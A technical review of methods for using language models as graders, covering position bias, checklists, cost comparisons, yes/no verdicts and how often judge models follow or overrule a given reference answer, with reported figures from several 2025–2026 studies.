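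Position bias is still severe in some recent models. Gondara and colleagues had three judges compare each of 4,000 responses with an identical copy, so the only correct verdict was a tie. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B called a tie in 95.8% and 99.6% of cases, but Nemotron 3 Nano did so in only 42.3% and strongly favoured the first position.

Even an unbiased comparison does not show whether either answer is correct. If the reference date is 1919 and two answers give 1920 and 1950, the first may win even though both are wrong. An answer's win rate also depends on the other answers, so the best of a weak group can score as high as the best of a strong one.

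Pairwise grading also loses the size of the difference between answers, because a narrow win counts the same as a wide one. *RankJudge* (2026) had judges score good and flawed conversations separately from 1 to 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the good ones more than 4 points higher on average, while the gap was less than 1 point for the three weakest judges. A user who needs both a ranking and a measure of quality can compare the answers with each other and then check the winner against the reference.

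### Checklists of yes/no points

A checklist replaces a single overall judgment with several yes/no criteria, such as whether the answer gives the right date and whether it names the cause. The score is the share of criteria that the answer meets, and important criteria can count more. Eight equally weighted criteria allow nine possible scores, and a user can see why an answer got its score. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a large example, the medical benchmark HealthBench, for which physicians wrote 48,562 criteria.

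Giving judges the same checklist can make their scores agree more. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, a strong model wrote a checklist of five to eight items for each question, and every judge used it. The rank correlation between judges was 0.82 with the checklists, compared with 0.35 for general quality scores. The researchers have not yet compared the judges' scores with human experts' scores, so the judges may just be making the same mistakes.

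Comparisons with human labels are less favourable. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested six ways of writing checklists with eight judges. Each judge graded every item ten times, and they used a checklist only where the judge's verdicts varied. This gave a statistically significant improvement in 20 of 48 combinations in pairwise grading, but in none in single-answer scoring. No way of writing checklists was best for every judge and task.

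A checklist misses any fault its questions don't cover, and good answers that pass every question still tie. More specific questions help only if they cover what people value in an answer. When there is a reference answer, the natural approach is to turn each of its essential facts into a question, but someone still has to decide which facts are essential.

Adding a sentence of criteria to the judge's prompt is a cheaper alternative. Lail and Markham wrote one for each type of question, for example telling the judge to check that the mathematical steps are correct. This raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 74.7% with one sample and from 81.5% to 83.6% with eight, at little extra cost.

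### Comparing the costs

Suppose a user grades four answers to one question. The instructions, question and reference take 600 tokens in total, each answer takes 500, a written explanation with a verdict takes 100, and an eight-point checklist takes 200. *AutoChecklist* (2026), a software toolkit, can put all the points in one call or each point in a separate call, so the table includes both.

| Method | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens |
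|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted score, no explanation | 4 | 4,400 | 4 |
| Eight samples per answer, with explanations | 32 | 35,200 | 3,200 |
| Every pair in both orders, with explanations | 12 | 19,200 | 1,200 |
| Checklist, all points in one call | 4 | 5,200 | about 160 |
| Checklist, one call per point | 32 | 36,000 | 32 |

If the service can return several samples from one request and charges for the prompt once, as in Lail and Markham's test, the method in the second row needs only 4 requests and 4,400 input tokens. The checklist figures don't include writing the list. Pairwise grading needs the longest prompts, so it reaches a token limit before the other methods. Its cost also grows fastest as the number of answers rises.

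The weighted score takes the least compute of these methods when token probabilities are available and the judge can grade without reasoning. On a hard problem, the judge may need to reason first, in which case repeated samples are a better way to measure its uncertainty.

### When a yes/no verdict is enough

A finer scale adds nothing when a question has one correct answer, the reference contains it, and partial answers earn no credit. The judge only has to decide whether the candidate answer matches. An answer that names the wrong city is wrong whether it scores 2 or 3, and the user would have to choose a pass mark to turn the score back into a verdict. A badly chosen pass mark can ruin the results, as it did for JudgeLM-7B on arithmetic problems.

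Yes/no verdicts can still produce a fine-grained score for the model under test. Over 1,000 questions, the share of correct answers moves in steps of 0.1 percentage points. A user can also correct this share for the judge's errors. Let p be the share of answers the judge accepts, q₁ the share of correct answers it accepts and q₀ the share of wrong answers it rejects. The true share of correct answers is then

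(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If a judge accepts 71% of all answers, and human labels on a sample show that it accepts 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, the corrected estimate of the share of correct answers is (0.71 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20), or 68%. This corrects the total but doesn't show which verdicts were wrong, and it works only if the sample resembles the rest of the answers.

A single yes/no verdict is too coarse for choosing among several acceptable answers. In Gondara and colleagues' study, two or more responses tied for the top score on 77% to 78% of prompts when judges could only accept or reject, compared with 40% to 47% when they used a 0–100 scale. A single verdict also hides partial success when an answer has to contain several facts. In that case, a separate yes/no verdict on each fact is more useful than a 7 out of 10.

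## Does the judge follow the reference?

When a reference answer conflicts with what the judge model learned in training, the judge may grade by the latter, even if it was instructed to use the reference.

### What a reference adds

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han and colleagues measured how well judges grade when they have a reference. They had each judge score an answer twice, swapping the order of the reference and the candidate answer, and averaged the two scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, an exact match in one order and a partial match in the other average to 0.75. Three people also marked each of the 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1.

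The annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.801, and the best judges agreed with the annotators about as well. The judges' kappa was 0.813 for Mixtral 8x22B, 0.812 for Gemma 3 27B, 0.792 for GPT-4.1, 0.768 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.728 for GPT-4o. Llama 3.2 1B did no better than chance. Agreement can be higher on short factual answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that its judge matched human labels on 98.0% of questions with one correct answer and 99.3% of questions with several.

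Agreement was lower in an applied check. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) used GPT-4o to mark answers to trivia, medical and other factual questions. The prompt contained both the correct answer and a known incorrect one. Two of the researchers marked 235 of the answers themselves. GPT-4o agreed with one of them on 90.2% and with the other on 86.0%, while the two researchers agreed with each other on 95.7%.

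These percentages correspond to 23, 33 and 10 disagreements. Since there were only two possible marks, GPT-4o must have agreed with the first rater on all 10 answers that the two raters marked differently, and disagreed with both raters on another 23. Judged by the marks the raters agreed on, it was therefore wrong on about one answer in ten, even though it had been given the correct answer.

Judges do much worse without a reference. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to accept wrong answers without one. Adding a reference changed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings. On a sample that people had also marked, the changes generally agreed with their marks.

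Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, measured the effect on questions that are very hard to answer from memory. The 755 questions are about perovskite solar cells, and many require a figure such as a median across many published devices. A program calculated the correct answers from 45,441 device records. Six systems answered every question, and only 20.4% of their 4,530 answers were correct.

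| Judge | Reference | Agreement (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Correct answers rejected (%) | Reported accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 99.4 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 20.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 84.9 | 11.1 | 30.7 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 88.4 | 10.3 | 16.6 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 55.2 | 45.7 | 41.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 85.0 | 17.0 | 7.3 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 49.2 | 58.0 | 22.4 | 62.1 |

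Because so few answers were correct, rejecting every answer would have given 79.6% agreement. Claude did only slightly better without a reference, at 84.9%, and both Qwen models did far worse. The Qwen judges also ranked the systems badly, giving first place to one that answered from memory and got only 4.2% of its answers right.

Giving Claude up to eight passages from the literature, instead of the reference, raised its agreement only to 86.1%. A few passages are not enough to confirm a median that depends on hundreds of papers.

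References don't always make such a large difference. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a six-language study in which the best judge had a kappa of 0.69 to 0.75 with references and 0.63 to 0.68 without them.

### Replacing the reference with a wrong one

On familiar questions, the reference and the judge's own knowledge usually lead to the same verdict, so high agreement doesn't show that the judge follows the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) separated the reference from the judge's knowledge by replacing correct references with wrong ones. They told the judge to grade by the reference, so the right verdict depended only on whether the candidate answer matched it.

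They took 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (general knowledge), PopQA (facts about people, works and places) and SciQ (science), and 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. They replaced each reference in two ways:

- A random swap uses another answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as one person's name for another's.
- A plausible swap uses a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5. The researchers kept it only if none of the 13 judges in the study thought it was correct.

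GPT-4o then wrote two candidate answers to each question, one stating the original reference and one stating the replacement. The researchers checked the swaps and the candidate answers by hand.

One NQ-Open question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference is Shere Khan, the tiger, and the random replacement is Bing Russell, an American actor. The two references and two candidate answers make four pairings. The last column shows how often GPT-4o gave the right verdict for each kind of pairing across all NQ-Open questions with random swaps.

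| Reference | Candidate answer | Right verdict | GPT-4o right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct | 94.5 |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect | 98.5 |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect | 91.7 |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct | 26.8 |

GPT-4o's accuracy averaged 96.5% with the original references and 59.3% with the replacements. Nearly all the drop came from the last pairing, where the candidate answer repeats the wrong reference. This looks like the easiest case, since the judge only has to match two identical names.

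A judge that ignored the reference and graded only from its own knowledge would also have failed the third pairing, because it would have accepted Shere Khan. GPT-4o almost always rejected such answers. It behaved as if an answer had to both match the reference and be true, so almost no answer could pass when the reference was wrong.

With random swaps on NQ-Open, nine of the 13 judges did worst on the last pairing. The other four did worst on the third pairing, where they sometimes accepted a true answer that contradicted the reference. Qwen-2.5-72B, for example, was right 64.6% of the time on the third pairing and 74.9% of the time on the last.

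### Which judges and which swaps

The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each judge lost when the reference was wrong. The first number in each cell is for random swaps and the second for plausible ones. A negative number means accuracy rose.

| Judge | SciQ | NQ-Open | FreshQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7 / 22.0 | 37.3 / 13.0 | 32.8 / 8.4 | 27.1 / 10.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.1 / 16.4 | 27.2 / 11.0 | 24.8 / 4.4 | 13.0 / 5.9 |
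| GPT-5 | 2.3 / 1.3 | 2.8 / 1.2 | 2.4 / 0.3 | 0.4 / 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 / 9.2 | 30.8 / 4.1 | 27.4 / 1.3 | 19.5 / 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41.1 / 11.3 | 27.6 / 3.5 | 23.9 / 1.5 | 13.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8 / 13.2 | 33.4 / 3.5 | 26.2 / 1.4 | 13.5 / 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 42.3 / 15.1 | 23.7 / 1.2 | 23.3 / 0.6 | 15.0 / 1.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 49.3 / 16.5 | 30.4 / 3.2 | 24.1 / 0.3 | 11.2 / 1.3 |
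| Qwen-2.5-72B | 57.6 / 15.7 | 24.2 / 5.3 | 16.2 / 2.0 | 7.3 / 0.3 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 44.3 / 16.5 | 23.7 / 3.4 | 23.2 / 1.3 | 11.9 / 0.3 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 49.3 / 19.1 | 28.9 / 5.8 | 28.4 / 1.7 | 13.0 / 1.4 |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning | 40.0 / 10.4 | 14.6 / 1.9 | 10.5 / 0.4 | 3.4 / −0.4 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning | 13.8 / 3.5 | 7.2 / 2.1 | 3.8 / −0.1 | 1.9 / −0.1 |

Random swaps did far more damage than plausible ones. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because an absurd reference conflicts more strongly with the judge model's stored knowledge. Real mistakes in an answer key are usually closer to plausible swaps, such as "glaciers" for "volcanoes" in a question about what makes up Iceland. The second number in each cell is therefore a better guide to everyday grading. It is still large for GPT-4o, which lost 22.0 points on SciQ.

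SciQ probably caused the largest drops because its questions cover stable scientific facts that the judges have learned well. Many PopQA questions are "who" questions, which still make sense with a different name as the answer.

Three further tests support the view that the judge's own knowledge causes the failures. When the researchers used the judge's own wrong answer as the replacement, the accuracy loss almost disappeared. Famous replacements, such as Dwayne Johnson as the actor who played the Elephant Man, lowered accuracy more than obscure ones. On FreshQA, judges followed a wrong reference more readily for facts that change quickly.

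Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models are no safer, and their results support this for models that answer without reasoning. Models trained to reason did much better. On NQ-Open with random swaps, the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost 7.2 points, while the ordinary version lost 28.9. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any dataset, so the problem is small for at least one strong model, but users of cheaper judges still have reason to test for it.

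### Prompts that did not solve the problem

The researchers tried four changes to GPT-4o's prompt. The first was a direct instruction to base the verdict only on the reference. The second used worked examples with swapped references. The third asked for written reasoning before the verdict, and the fourth took a majority vote over several of these reasoned responses. The table again shows the points of accuracy lost with random and plausible swaps.

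| Dataset | Standard prompt | Direct instruction | Worked examples | Reasoning first | Reasoning and majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 48.7 / 22.0 | 34.1 / 20.2 | 49.2 / 26.6 | 66.2 / 17.8 | 65.4 / 11.8 |
| NQ-Open | 37.3 / 13.0 | 22.5 / 11.2 | 33.3 / 15.6 | 40.3 / 8.1 | 42.7 / 7.1 |
| FreshQA | 32.8 / 8.4 | 21.5 / 7.4 | 28.4 / 9.2 | 35.0 / 2.1 | 39.6 / 1.9 |
| PopQA | 27.1 / 10.9 | 18.5 / 10.4 | 25.9 / 12.4 | 15.7 / 2.3 | 16.7 / 2.0 |

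The direct instruction was the only change that helped on every dataset for both kinds of swap, but much of the loss remained. Worked examples made results worse for plausible swaps on all four datasets. Written reasoning helped with plausible swaps but made results worse for random swaps on three of the four datasets.

To find out why, Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which GPT-4o had been right with the standard prompt and wrong after reasoning. In its written reasoning for all 50, GPT-4o used its own knowledge to override the reference. In the Bing Russell case, it wrote that the reference was incorrect, that the candidate answer repeated the mistake and that the correct answer was Shere Khan. It then marked the answer incorrect. Its facts were right, but it had been instructed to grade the answer against the reference.

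Changing the template can also worsen the results. GPT-4o lost 74.3 points on SciQ under random swaps when it used a grading prompt from an earlier study.

### JudgeLM's claim

Zhu and colleagues present it as a strength that JudgeLM follows the reference, because a user can then change its preference by changing the reference, without retraining. Their evidence is the riddle about birds on a tree, in which JudgeLM's scores favoured whichever answer the reference gave. Lee and colleagues mention training with references as a possible remedy for judges that don't follow them, provided that the examples include references that contradict what the model has already learned.

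The riddle shows that JudgeLM can follow a changed reference, but one example can't show how often it does. The test is also mild, because both answers to the riddle are familiar and neither is absurd. JudgeLM's training may also limit how far the result generalizes. Zhu and colleagues removed obviously incorrect references from the training data, so JudgeLM was probably trained on few strong conflicts between a reference and its own knowledge. It was also trained on GPT-4's verdicts, and if those sometimes went against the reference, JudgeLM may have learned to do the same.

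Lee and colleagues tested 13 judges, but not JudgeLM. Running JudgeLM on their four pairings would show whether it follows the reference, and whether writing the score before the explanation leaves it less opportunity to argue against the reference.

### When the reference is incomplete

A judge that follows the reference closely will reject correct answers that the reference leaves out. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a question that asks for both the source and the end of a river, with a reference that names only the end. In the paper's development data of 624 answers, a yes/no judge with references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete.

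Legal questions show a similar imbalance. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%. People marked 72% of the answers correct, so the judge rejected 15% of the correct ones. Some of the wrongly rejected answers were consistent with the official answer but less specific.

Feng and colleagues built a grader called FactForm that can look beyond the reference. It works in four steps:

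1. A model writes search queries from the question alone, without seeing the candidate answer, and software retrieves passages from Wikipedia.
2. The model summarises the relevant facts in a short note.
3. The judge receives the question, the references, the note and the candidate answer, and fills in a form with fixed choices.
4. A program turns the choices into a score from 0 to 1.

An answer that matches a reference gets 1, regardless of the note. If an answer differs from every reference, it gets 1 when the note supports it and 0 when the note contradicts it. The judge's own knowledge counts only when the note doesn't settle the matter, giving 0.75 for "correct", 0.5 for "unsure" and 0 for "incorrect". If the answer contains a false statement about what the question asks, the program multiplies the score by 0.25. The final score is 90% this result and 10% the judge's estimate of the probability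 that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer.

The researchers tested FactForm on 998 new answers to trivia and general-knowledge questions. People looked up the facts for 400 of them and could label 384 as correct or incorrect. The researchers estimated that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect by the dataset's reference-based labels were correct, while only about 4% of those marked correct were wrong.

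In the table, the error on wrong answers is the average score they received, and the error on correct answers is how far their average score fell below 1. All the graders used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

| Grader | Error on wrong answers | Error on correct answers | Average of the two | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no judge with references | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 | 0.894 |
| Five-point judge with references | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.930 |
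| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 | 0.985 |

FactForm rejected far fewer correct answers than the yes/no judge but was more lenient towards wrong ones. Without the retrieved facts, its average error was 0.087, still lower than the other judges', which suggests that the form and the judge's own knowledge also helped.

FactForm's advantage disappears when the references are good. On answers that the dataset marked correct, it had an average error of 0.244, against 0.192 for the yes/no judge. It also cost about four times as much per answer, and its average error was no lower than that of the reference-based judges when GPT-6.1 Terra replaced DeepSeek as the judge. FactForm is most useful when many references are incomplete or out of date.

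A reference can mislead the judge even if everything in it is true. When many answers are acceptable, as with news summaries, a single reference shows only one of them. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, giving the judge the source article made its complaints about summaries more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. The judge probably treated differences from the reference summary as mistakes.

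### When to overrule the reference

Whether the judge is wrong to overrule the reference depends on what the user wants to measure. If the answer must match a company's rules, the plot of a novel or a fact that changed after the judge's training, the reference contains information the judge lacks, so the judge should follow it even when it looks wrong. If the user wants to know whether an answer is true, the reference is only evidence, and a strong judge may have better evidence.

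Mistakes in references are common enough to matter. Feng and colleagues checked the reference lists for 52 questions and found 38 acceptable and 11 partly wrong. They could not reach a verdict on the other three.

A badly worded question can also cause a conflict. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports that 29 of 30 checked verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the reference correctly. The exception was a verdict on the question "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" The intended question was who plays the girl in the 2003 film, but the candidate answer explained that the boy and girl in the story have no names. The judge accepted this answer although it didn't match the reference. The answer was reasonable for the question as written, so the question needed correcting more than the verdict did.

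A simple calculation shows why a judge should not overrule references automatically. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 references are wrong and the judge flags 32 of them. It also flags 5% of the 960 correct references, or 48, so only 40% of its 80 flags are justified. If the judge overruled every reference it flagged, it would use a wrong answer for 56 questions, because it would reject 48 correct references and miss 8 wrong ones. If it always followed the reference, it would use a wrong answer for 40. If a person checked the 80 flagged references and resolved them correctly, only the 8 missed errors would remain.

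### Recording the conflict

A single "correct" or "incorrect" cannot show whether the judge rejected an answer because it differs from the reference or because it repeats a faulty one. The judge can instead fill in separate fields:

| Field | Entry for the Bing Russell case |
|---|---|
| Does the answer match the reference? | Yes |
| Does outside evidence support the answer? | No |
| Does the judge believe the answer is true? | No |
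| Does the judge believe the reference is true? | No |

A program can then take the verdict from the first field if the user wants to measure agreement with the reference, and send every conflict to a person. The score no longer depends on how the judge resolves the conflict, but the objection stays on record. If the person finds the reference is wrong, the program can recalculate the verdicts for every answer to that question without calling the judge again.

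FactForm already has separate fields for the match with the reference, the note's verdict and the judge's own knowledge. But it skips the note and knowledge fields when an answer matches a reference, so in the Bing Russell case only the field for false statements could reveal the problem. If the judge marked the answer false there, the score would fall from 1 to about 0.23. That drop is sensible for measuring truth but wrong for measuring agreement with the reference.

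Even with separate fields, the judge's own knowledge may influence whether it calls two answers the same in the first field. Feng and colleagues used the datasets' own references, so their results don't show how well the form handles deliberately swapped ones. Users can test this on a small sample by swapping some references and running all four pairings.

Another check takes less work and also suits long answers. In *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, the judges also grade three control answers for each case: the case's own reference solution, the reference solution to a different case, and a restatement of the facts. The first should score near the top and the other two near the bottom. If the case's own solution scores poorly, either the judge isn't following the reference or it has found something wrong with it, and a person should read the reference and the judge's grading.
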